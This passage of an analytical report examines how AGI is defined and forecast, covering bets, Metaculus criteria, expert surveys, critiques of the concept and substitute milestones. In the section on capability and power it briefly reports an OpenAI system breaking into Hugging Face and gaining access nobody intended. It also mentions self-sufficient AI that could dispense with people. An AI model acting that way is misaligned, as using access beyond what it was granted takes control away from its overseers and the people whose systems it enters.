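Some people now use the list as a test that any AGI must pass, which was not its purpose. Fortune's report *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) presented the list as things that a well-educated adult can do, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays. The economist Basil Halperin told Fortune that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". But Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that seven would show its absence. Hardly any human could manage eight. The list combines two earlier lists by Marcus, one for AGI and one for intelligence on a par with leading humans. A reader pointed out under the original post that tasks 7 to 9 go well beyond AGI, and that the terms of the bet probably favoured Marcus.

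Forrester made the same complaint in September 2026 and said it had written down its own criteria in August 2025. The criteria required software that learns new skills, collaborates with people and machines, and builds tools. Forrester said Astra was "just barely over the thresholds" for two of the three and that its collaboration was weak, but announced AGI anyway. It said this came "a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible", although its own forecast for this first stage had been 2026 to 2030. Fixing criteria in advance helps less when the firm that wrote them also decides whether a machine meets them.

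### An old video game

Metaculus has used fixed criteria for longer. In January 2020 Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single unified system would be able to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks, for example, what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big";
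- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, working from images of the pages;
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

In 2020 these were sensible proxies for general ability, because a typical graduate could do all four and no system could. By 2026 they were an odd collection. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, that machines had met all but the last. He said GPT-3 had passed the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test.

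The Turing test criterion is open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes it as the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the machine fail. The Loebner contest stopped around 2020 without awarding its silver prize, so there is no winner to compare a new machine with. Metaculus's administrators interpreted the criterion as requiring reasonably well-informed judges, but the people who mistook GPT-4.5 for a human were students and paid volunteers who had five minutes to decide.

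The *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion is clear, but it may no longer measure anything important. By 2018, specialised programs had got much further in the game than the criterion requires, though with far more practice. A general model would have to meet it within the practice limit, and somebody would have to bother to run the test. A trader quoted under the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on the prediction site Manifold bet against it for this reason, citing the game and the "unified system" rule.

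The forecasts for this question, and for a harder one about "general" AI, moved as follows.

| Date of forecast | Median for "weakly general" AI | Median for "general" AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | 2026 | |
| Later in 2025 | April 2027 | |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both dates were once much later. The Decoder reported a forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years sooner than forecasters had expected in early 2020. But during 2025 the Metaculus date became later by a year or more, even though AI models were improving rapidly. This was probably because forecasters noticed that the remaining criteria were awkward and that no company had much to gain from meeting them, not because they had grown more pessimistic about AI. If so, the forecast partly depended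 on whether anyone would bother to test an AI on a forty-year-old game under the right conditions. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by asking whether a task is feasible, but that leaves more to their judges.

### Letter and spirit

The question about "general" AI was meant to be stricter. It requires passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test and having a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The system must also score at least 90 per cent on a set of programming problems and at least 75 per cent in every subject of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, with an average of 90. Dan Hendrycks, who later led the work on an AGI score out of 100, helped create both the programming problems and MMLU.

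In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of MMLU and found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions, including some with the wrong answer marked as correct. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below the 75 per cent needed to pass, while one that had memorised the answer key would pass. Whoever resolves the forecast could apply the criteria as written and penalise the system that knows more virology, or correct the exam so that it tests what was intended, a change the forecasters had not agreed to.

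Criteria can stop matching what people meant by them, by proving either too easy or too hard. The Winograd test became too easy because machines learned to answer such questions without becoming general in the way its designers expected. Building the model car could prove too hard, since a machine might transform science and office work years before a robot could do it. Such mismatches have more time to develop the longer a question stays open, and questions about AGI stay open for a long time.

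In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) think that prediction sites' forecasts of AGI are systematically too early, because criteria that somebody can check usually describe a narrower target, which is easier to reach. Some forecasters share the worry. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small market on Manifold played with the site's own currency, traders gave a 76 per cent chance that the system that settles the Metaculus question won't really be AGI. That market has its own weakness, because its result depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

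One remedy is to let the criteria change. The Turing test behind a Manifold countdown clock, quoted in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, came with a note that the criteria were a draft and might be updated to suit the spirit of the question. That helps if the test turns out to be silly, but it may change what people have already bet on. The creator of one Manifold market on AGI deleted their account, leaving the traders to discuss which rules should apply.

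Another remedy is to rely on a person's judgment instead of a test. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters considered, among other things, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Errors in a test's answer key are unlikely to mislead him, but forecasters have to predict his judgment as well as the progress of AI, including how cautious he is and whether he will still be alive.

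Better forecasting won't solve the problem either, because even an ideal forecaster would only predict more accurately how somebody will apply the literal wording of a bad question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reported that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but complained that prediction markets and Metaculus were constantly "gaming resolution criteria".

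### Sixty-nine years from a change of wording

Surveys of experts avoid some of these difficulties because nobody has to decide who won. But the experts still have to understand the question, and small changes in wording can change their answers a lot.

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues report the following results for this survey and the 2022 one.

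| Survey | Median for HLMI | Median for full automation of labour | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The experts predicted that full automation of labour would come 69 years after HLMI. But it should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires machines to be deployed throughout the economy. Some respondents may have understood the question that way, but the survey told them to think about feasibility rather than adoption. The order of the questions is another likely cause. Before answering about full automation, respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have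 just thought about occupations such as priest or politician may well give a later date than people asked about "every task" in general.

Sarma and colleagues report that the form of the question can move estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the 13-year shift in the median forecast for HLMI between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Many people took that shift as important news about AI, and it probably was, because the two surveys asked similar questions in a similar way. But comparing surveys that asked different questions is not a safe way to measure a trend.

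The term HLMI is easy to misread because surveys define it differently. In the 2023 survey, it means machines that can do every task. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom set a much lower bar, machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The RAND review, which language models largely drafted under human supervision, gives the correct definition for the 2023 survey in its summary but substitutes Müller and Bostrom's in a later chapter. The review was meant to explain the definitions and still mixed them up, so readers who see only a headline are likely to confuse them too.

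The newer survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was more careful. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, compared with performance in 2025. It must also cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists.

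The median expert put an 80 per cent chance on AGI arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, said 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, the experts' overall chance reaches 50 per cent only when their conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent. Their conditional chances were 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, which puts the overall halfway point around 2057. Even this careful announcement has a footnote that summarises the definition as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work, which is stricter than beating the 90th percentile.

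The 2023 and 2026 surveys defined AGI differently, so the change in the median forecast from 2047 to 2050 doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic. The newer definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, which should make the date earlier, but it also requires a product on the market and the agreement of a panel. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists. Each median was 24 years away at the time. Sarma and colleagues mention an old suspicion, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked.

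### The targets now in use

Sarma and colleagues list eight targets that forecasters use. Besides economic work, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the ability of a well-educated adult, the targets are machines that match the best professional at virtually every mental task, pursue goals without being told how, automate AI research, do original science, or transform society. They also distinguish the date when a system first exists from the dates when people use it widely and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects little effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

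In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Some forecasters still don't say what would count as AGI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone can mark an AGI prediction, examined the *State of AI Report* that the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026. The report's ninth and last prediction for the next twelve months is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Benaich marks his own predictions every year, fairly strictly. Of the previous ten, he marked two as passes, five as partial passes and three as failures. He also requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but he can't apply that rule to "AGI 2027" because it states no conditions.

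### What a settled bet would settle

Criteria written in advance make it harder for people to change their definitions later. In March 2026 Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg noticed that he did not mention this test when he announced AGI again in September, and a market analyst told her that such a company was still "a hypothetical". If Huang had bet on the test, he would have been asked to name the company. But a bet binds only the people who make it. If the judges find eight successes in 2027, Marcus will owe 2,000 dollars to charity, but other sceptics can still say that they never liked his list.

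Fixing criteria in advance also helps expose real disagreement. In 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 per cent. Everyone knew which seven mathematical problems counted, so the two groups must have disagreed about machines or mathematics rather than the meaning of a word. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, fourteen years before the deadline. We can see which group was closer without deciding whether the model was AGI.

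Dated predictions also let people check who tends to be wrong and in which direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly: advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd found that he had also predicted slower progress than occurred. He could not have discovered this if he had predicted only that AI would become "very capable".

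Fixing the criteria in advance can't show that they capture what people mean by AGI. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Those are good reasons for two people arranging a bet, but they have nothing to do with whether general intelligence requires the ability to cook. Their list also has no task that requires months of learning on the job, which many people would consider essential. If a system passed all ten tasks but couldn't learn this way, Brundage would win fairly, but someone who thinks AGI must be able to learn a job would have no reason to change their mind.

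## The argument that the concept itself is flawed

Careful attempts to define AGI may keep failing because the concept itself is flawed. Critics give four different reasons for thinking so. Some argue that no mind is general, so no machine could be an artificial general intelligence. Others argue that "general" has no meaning until someone specifies the tasks and resources, that the concept presents some people's values as a technical goal, or that nothing in particular would follow from the arrival of AGI. Evidence for one of these arguments often doesn't support another, but they are easy to conflate, as Togelius (2025) partly does in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*.

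### Is any mind general?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". His main evidence was humans, who he said are terrible at chess because they lack the memory to search through the possible moves. He said we think of ourselves as general only because of an illusion. Demis Hassabis replied on social media that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

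LeCun and three co-authors set out the argument more fully two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since he loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. Bats navigate by echoes far better than we do. And a human mind can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, or rules that give an answer for every input. If the input is thirty yes-or-no facts and the answer is yes or no, there are about a billion possible inputs and two to the power of a billion possible rules. Most of those rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one would be to memorise a billion answers.

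They also rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when you average over all possible problems. Suppose you see nine digits, each 0 or 1, and have to predict the tenth. Half of the possible rows that begin with those nine digits continue with 0 and half with 1, so averaged over all of them, no prediction method does better than a coin flip.

But the problems we meet are an uneven sample of all possible problems, because the world is regular. For example, night follows day, and dropped cups fall. A mind that exploits such regularities can be good at many things people care about, which is all that "general" ordinarily requires. A hospital can likewise be general without treating animals.

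In a more ambitious reply, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and argued that brains are "approximate Turing Machines", able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these. They could have added that the standard is too easy to meet. A short program that tried every possible program in turn would eventually find one that fitted whatever data it was given, and nobody would call that general intelligence.

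His better point was that people invented chess, science and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, which he called amazing. This counts against Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that humans adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. People can learn calculus, though they did not evolve to do it. They also wrote the chess programs that beat Carlsen and built sonar to locate objects by echo, as bats do.

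Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can learn to outdo humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. The proposed measure is how quickly the system learns new skills. This resembles Chollet's definition, except that Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" and the use of human performance as the benchmark.

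They say a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they criticize earlier definitions, listed in a table, on these grounds. OpenAI's appears twice, once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess. Their own definition isn't much better. It covers every human task and more, which makes it broader than most definitions of AGI, and it still uses humans as the standard of comparison. They admit they haven't defined which tasks are useful. Even when speed is what's measured, somebody still has to decide how much each task counts.

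Goldfeder and colleagues advise building specialists. They say that an AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds the laundry. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, is a good example of a specialist, and LeCun (2026) has said that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he mentions a hope for more generic ones. GPT-6 Astra is evidence against specialising, since a single model got nearly full marks on both research mathematics and unfamiliar games. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system may succeed if it sends each question to a specialised part of itself. Such a system can be general to its users and specialised inside, like the hospital.

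LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about machines than their language suggests. At Davos in January 2026, both said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). In a later post reported by The Decoder, LeCun endorsed a saying based on the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". Many people would accept that as a description of general intelligence.

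His argument does show that abilities can exceed human ones in both level and range, so a definition modelled on people will leave out some valuable things, such as predicting the shape of a protein. It also gives him a fair complaint about the name. In a February 2025 talk, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called "AGI" "kind of a misnomer" and preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence". But a misnomer can still refer to something, as "guinea pig" does.

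### General at what?

Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and other AI researchers have objected that AGI is "unscoped", and so not a valid goal for engineers. Bender and Hanna repeated the criticism on their podcast in December 2025. Engineers need to know what a system has to do before they can design it, and AGI is apparently supposed to do everything.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, states this objection mathematically. He defines AGI as a relation between a machine and four things: a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget for computing, memory, practice, time and tools. The machine must meet nine requirements, which include breadth, learning, robustness, well-judged confidence and staying within constraints. He proves several theorems and concludes that a claim of AGI that doesn't specify the tasks and resources is undefined rather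 than false.

His main result is that a machine can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. He proves this by taking one task the machine does well and one it does badly, then imagining a world that contains only the first and another that contains only the second. The proof is correct, but nobody would test for breadth with a single task. Sensible mixes can also give different verdicts, which makes the result matter more. A machine that succeeds at 95 per cent of office tasks and 30 per cent of physical ones would pass a 90 per cent overall threshold if physical tasks made up 7 per cent of the mix, but fail if they made up 8 per cent.

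Majumdar also argues that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop a machine from being AGI. His proof adds tasks that the machine always fails, and it works only if their share is larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. A machine that fails 1 per cent of tasks, under a definition that allows 5 per cent, stays within the limit until the added tasks make up about 4 per cent of the mix. If it already fails 4.9 per cent, about a tenth of 1 per cent is enough. Very small changes therefore matter only for a machine already close to the limit, as on any test with a pass mark.

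Two of the other results are weaker than they look. One is that no machine can be robust if some change to the tasks, such as rewording them, makes it do worse on any share of them, however small. The proof works only if no failures are allowed, but his own requirement allows some. If rewording makes the machine fail one task in 1,000 and the definition allows one in 20, the machine still meets the requirement.

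The other concerns how well skills carry over to new tasks. If a machine practises on *n* tasks and absorbs an amount of information *I* from them, the expected gap between its average score on those tasks and its true average is at most √(2*I*/*n*). If *I* is 50 and there are 10,000 tasks, the limit is ten percentage points. Majumdar concludes that when *I* is small, good practice results can't show that the machine will do well elsewhere. The formula implies the opposite, because a smaller *I* lowers the limit on the gap and makes the practice scores more trustworthy.

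The most dramatic theorem is that no computer program can certify AGI. It rests on a 1953 result by the mathematician Henry Rice, which is related to Turing's proof about programs that never stop. The theorem rules out a program that can judge any possible machine from its description and is never wrong, but not one that is right about the machines people actually build and sometimes answers "don't know". If the list of tasks and the time limit are both finite, the program can run the machine on every task. Majumdar infers that plans for AI to improve itself are "ill-posed" if they require it to certify that its successor is AGI. But the AI would need only good evidence that its successor was better, which it could get by testing, as human engineers do.

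These results rule out a machine that is general for every possible mix of tasks, which few people mean by AGI. "Waterproof" is relative in the same way. No watch keeps out water at every depth forever, so a diver needs to know how deep a watch can go, but someone who only washes dishes doesn't. The word still has a meaning, just as Irving's Bay Area is a real place without an exact edge.

The remaining part of the argument is useful advice for anyone near the boundary. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI is consistent with most of that advice, since it specifies the occupations, the standard and the cost. The question is therefore not a "category error", which is what Majumdar calls AGI timelines. The announcements about Astra in September 2026 specified none of these things, so his complaint applies fully to them.

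### Whose idea of intelligence?

Choosing the tasks that define AGI is not a purely technical decision, because it also means deciding which abilities are worth having. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a "thick" concept, a philosopher's term for one that both describes and evaluates. Health is also a thick concept, because calling somebody healthy describes the state of their body and judges that state to be good.

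Some of these decisions are easy to see. Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's head of AI, has proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, which rewards a talent for making money. Leaving out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work. A less obvious decision is whether to compare a machine with one person or a group. Most tests use one person, but Nick Bostrom also compares machines with the combined intellect of humanity, and a machine that beats any accountant might not match a firm of them.

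Most definitions also treat intelligence as skill at reaching whatever goal a system is given. On that view, Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the world into paperclips could be extremely intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence might include judging which goals are worth pursuing. Developers who adopted that definition would try to build machines that could object to their instructions, which some people would welcome and others would find alarming.

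Unger and Narayanan (2026) make a related criticism in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*. They think the AI industry is almost entirely devoted to automating human labour and sees AGI as the completion of that project. They would like more work on AI that makes people more capable, alone or in teams. A definition that counts only what a machine can do by itself leaves out what it helps people do, such as letting a nurse look after twice as many patients equally well.

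Other critics focus on the origins of the term and the debate. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even "artificial intelligence" began as a marketing term, which a few researchers in the 1950s used to group diverse problems and appeal to funders. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace the present debate to the science fiction of the 1990s. Both histories help explain why people find the idea of AGI exciting, but neither shows that it is mistaken, because sound ideas can have dubious origins, as chemistry did in attempts to make gold.

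A concept can depend on value judgments and still be meaningful. Doctors can disagree about whether short-sightedness is a disease and still agree that a patient has measles. Once people have chosen a definition of AGI, whether a machine meets it is largely a question of fact. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say they don't regard value-laden assumptions as a flaw. They object that companies and technical experts make most of the choices, while the people most likely to be harmed have little say.

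They don't think publishing the experts' assumptions would be enough, because outsiders often can't work out what the alternatives would have been. They give the example of the United Nations' climate reports, for which developed countries supplied 89 per cent of the government reviews of the summaries for policymakers. They would prefer to involve the people affected, for instance through citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue. They would judge intelligence in its social setting as well as by isolated tests.

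A citizens' assembly would be a good way to decide what companies should build and what the law should forbid, but not to find out whether Astra can keep a firm's accounts. Two assemblies might also choose different definitions, which would add to the ambiguity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues might not mind, since they want many competing views and doubt that the concept of AGI is worth keeping.

They also propose that the social harm a mistake would cause should influence which definition we accept. That harm should certainly influence decisions. If ignoring a dangerous machine would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a regulator should act once the chance of danger passes 10 per cent. But it seems clearer to keep one definition and let people act on it at different probabilities. Otherwise a cautious regulator and a hopeful investor would mean different things by the same term.

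The criticism is strongest against definitions that companies wrote themselves. OpenAI's charter commits the company to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI by economically valuable work. That definition reflects a view of what people should want from machines, which the company chose without the public's involvement.

### A milestone without an event

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) soon after OpenAI released o3, which some commentators called AGI. They ask why, if AGI is so momentous, it wasn't obvious whether anyone had built it. They argue that the atomic bomb was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and it soon changed the world. They expect that AGI's arrival will not be obvious and will not change the world soon afterward.

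Their main reason is that a technology affects the economy only as people adopt it. Firms have to develop products, train staff and reorganise, and governments have to change laws. These changes took decades with electricity and computers. Growth during the industrial revolution averaged less than 3 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, an economy is about a third larger after a decade and 19 times as large after a century, so life can change completely without any one year standing out.

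They also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people let it do. They argue that we can keep AI as a tool under human supervision however capable it becomes, so no level of capability marks the point at which people lose control.

Finally, they think no definition of AGI can do what people want from it. A definition based on effects depends on the world as well as the machine, so we can apply it only after the effects have occurred. We can apply one based on tests right away, but passing the tests may be weak evidence of what the effects will be.

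Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI can't outperform a medical researcher, whatever its abilities, because society won't let it run large experiments on people. But a surgeon who moves abroad doesn't become less skilful because her licence isn't valid there, and Morris and colleagues' definition already allows for this difference between ability and permission. Kapoor and Narayanan are more convincing when they say that nobody can be sure of such abilities without trying the system in the messy conditions of real work.

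Capability and power are not completely separate either. When one of OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, it gained access nobody had meant to give it. A more capable system has more ways of getting power on its own, though one incident doesn't show that people will lose control.

They also wrote that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. In May 2025, however, it would have had large implications for Microsoft, whose contract still contained the AGI clause. These would have come from the declaration itself, not from what the system could do, but anyone who had signed such a contract could not ignore them.

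The most serious difficulty is that some consequences don't depend on wide adoption. A company could use AI to speed up its own AI research without anyone else adopting it. In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that this could accelerate progress without limit, but they accepted that they might be wrong and that the effects could then be sudden. They added that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, because a system might be AGI and still be far from improving itself in this way, or might be close to doing so without being AGI.

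They have since given this possibility more prominence. In a July 2026 keynote lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is such a break, though he still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced an organisation that will gather evidence on self-improving AI, among other things. They call advanced AI transformative, but this is less of a reversal than it may sound, since the essay that began the project, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), had already counted electricity as a "normal" technology.

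Kapoor and Narayanan make a good case against planning around the day a company announces AGI, but they don't show that the concept is empty. People save for middle age even though it has no exact starting date, and AGI could likewise be worth planning for without one.

### Four replacements

If the term causes so much trouble, people could stop using it. Togelius wants anyone who relies on "AGI" in an argument to replace it with something more precise, and warns that doing so may change the argument. Toner notes that people often use the term to predict that life will change once AI reaches some point, and advises them to name the point and explain why it matters. The table lists her four suggestions for what to say instead and the main question each leaves open.

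| Milestone | Why it would matter | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully automated AI research and development | AI might rapidly improve AI | how much human help "fully" allows |
| AI as adaptable as humans | people who lost their jobs might never find others | which humans, and adapting to what |
| Self-sufficient AI | it could survive without people, and so dispense with them | how long it must manage alone |
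| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | we should treat it very differently | how anyone could tell |

Automated research is a much more precise concept than AGI because it concerns one kind of work and its effects can be measured. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time, while people do the rest at their old speed. If the steps have to happen one after another, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. It would be ten times as fast with AI doing 90 per cent of the work and 100 times as fast at 99 per cent, although shortages of computing power could slow this down. "Fully automated" is still vague, but a forecaster can specify a speed instead, such as ten times the pace of 2025.

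"As adaptable as humans" is hardly an improvement, because it is close to ARC Prize's definition of AGI and people could argue about it in the same ways. But Toner's reason for caring about adaptability suggests a better test. Workers who lose their jobs to machines have usually moved to new kinds of work, which they couldn't do if machines learned that work just as quickly. Researchers could therefore train people and a machine for an occupation new to both and see which is ready first.

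Self-sufficiency is the clearest of the four in principle. The AI would have to produce its own energy and chips, and repair whatever broke. But a data centre might run for some time without people before anything failed, so the definition needs a minimum period, perhaps 50 years. Nobody could safely run the test, and a clear pass would come too late to serve as a warning.

Moral status is a different kind of problem. Whether a machine can suffer may have a definite answer that nobody knows how to find, in which case more exact wording won't help. It is still worth naming as a separate question, so that people worried about suffering and people worried about unemployment don't talk past each other.

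Toner's milestones therefore remove much of the ambiguity of "AGI" but only some of its vagueness. Nobody would take "self-sufficient AI" to mean o3 with a web browser. Each milestone also comes with a consequence, so in a borderline case people can ask whether that consequence is likely to follow. This answers much of Kapoor and Narayanan's objection, and the first milestone is close to the case they concede.

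People also use "AGI" to say that AI still has a long way to go. For this, Toner suggests "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" or, in one word, "superintelligence", which she thought was still distant enough to indicate a direction. That word has since become ambiguous because of political use rather than progress in AI. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", and his government now uses the term for AI of every kind. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that such language distorts people's understanding of computer systems and misdirects their concern.

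Other substitutes have had problems too. LeCun has backed two in about a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI", and Togelius praises him for describing it in detail. But Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the description mixes what a system can do, such as proving theorems, with what people allow it to do, such as ordering materials and directing experiments.

### In defence of a fuzzy word

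Toner doesn't object to fuzzy concepts in general. She mentions love, life, justice and freedom, which are useful as long as listeners understand roughly what the speaker means. Someone who wants to keep the term "AGI" could build on her example of life. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive but still study them, because little of their work depends on the answer.

Justice is a more interesting case, because a great deal depends on it. Courts convict people of defined offences, such as theft, with conditions that a jury can check, rather than of injustice. But we still need the word "justice" to say that a law is bad or has missed something. We can use "AGI" in a similar way alongside Toner's list. Suppose a system transformed medicine, law and chemistry but left AI research to people, learned new jobs slowly, needed human engineers to keep its power on and had no feelings.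 It would meet none of her four milestones, but many people would still want to say that something like AGI had arrived and that the list was missing an entry.

The comparison with justice also shows the limits of the defence. People call for justice and measure laws against it, but they don't announce that it arrived on a particular date. Brockman's "AGI era" might survive as a loose description of a period, like "the industrial age", but Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, and that claim requires a threshold that AI has crossed.

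## How astronomy, medicine and physics settled disputed definitions

Checking Huang's claim that AGI has arrived would require a threshold for AGI. Other fields have also suddenly needed a threshold for a familiar word. Astronomers had to decide whether Pluto was a planet, doctors whether a patient on a ventilator was dead, and physicists which of several conflicting thermometers was right. The astronomers, doctors and historians who wrote about these cases were not thinking of AI, so the parallels with AGI are this report's own.

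The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the general procedure explication, which means replacing a loose concept with a more exact one that suits a purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, fruitful (useful for stating laws, for example), and as simple as those aims allow. Biologists who stopped counting whales as fish gave up some similarity to the old concept of fish for one that was more informative about animals. Carnap didn't think any explication was uniquely correct, and people with different purposes can use different ones.

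The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a vague concept with a precise one, as Carnap proposed, changes the subject. A woman who fears losing her job to AGI may say that defining it as a score of 100 on a certain test does not address her fear. Carnap answered that many old problems came from loose wording and deserve to disappear. That is sometimes true, but her fear does not come from loose wording. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies Carnap's idea to AGI and asks what the concept would have to do for the people who use it, instead of what AGI "really" means.

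### Planet: a vote

In 2005 a team led by Mike Brown discovered Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune that is slightly smaller than Pluto but about 25 per cent more massive. If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to see why Eris wasn't. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) was under pressure to decide quickly because it had different procedures for naming planets and small bodies, and felt unable to name Eris until it had classified it. *Moons Are Planets* (Metzger, Grundy and colleagues, 2021) argues that the IAU should have changed its naming procedure and left the scientific question open.

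One IAU working group had already failed to agree. Another committee, which included historians and writers, worked in secret and produced the IAU's draft of 16 August 2006, under which the Solar System would have had 12 planets, including Pluto and Eris. Astronomers who study orbits objected that the draft ignored whether a body dominates its surroundings. In about four days they wrote an alternative, which IAU members approved in Prague on 24 August. Under the new definition, a planet:

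- orbits the Sun;
- has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round;
- has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto is round and orbits the Sun, but it shares its region with thousands of other icy bodies, so astronomers reclassified it as a "dwarf planet", which, despite the name, is not a kind of planet.

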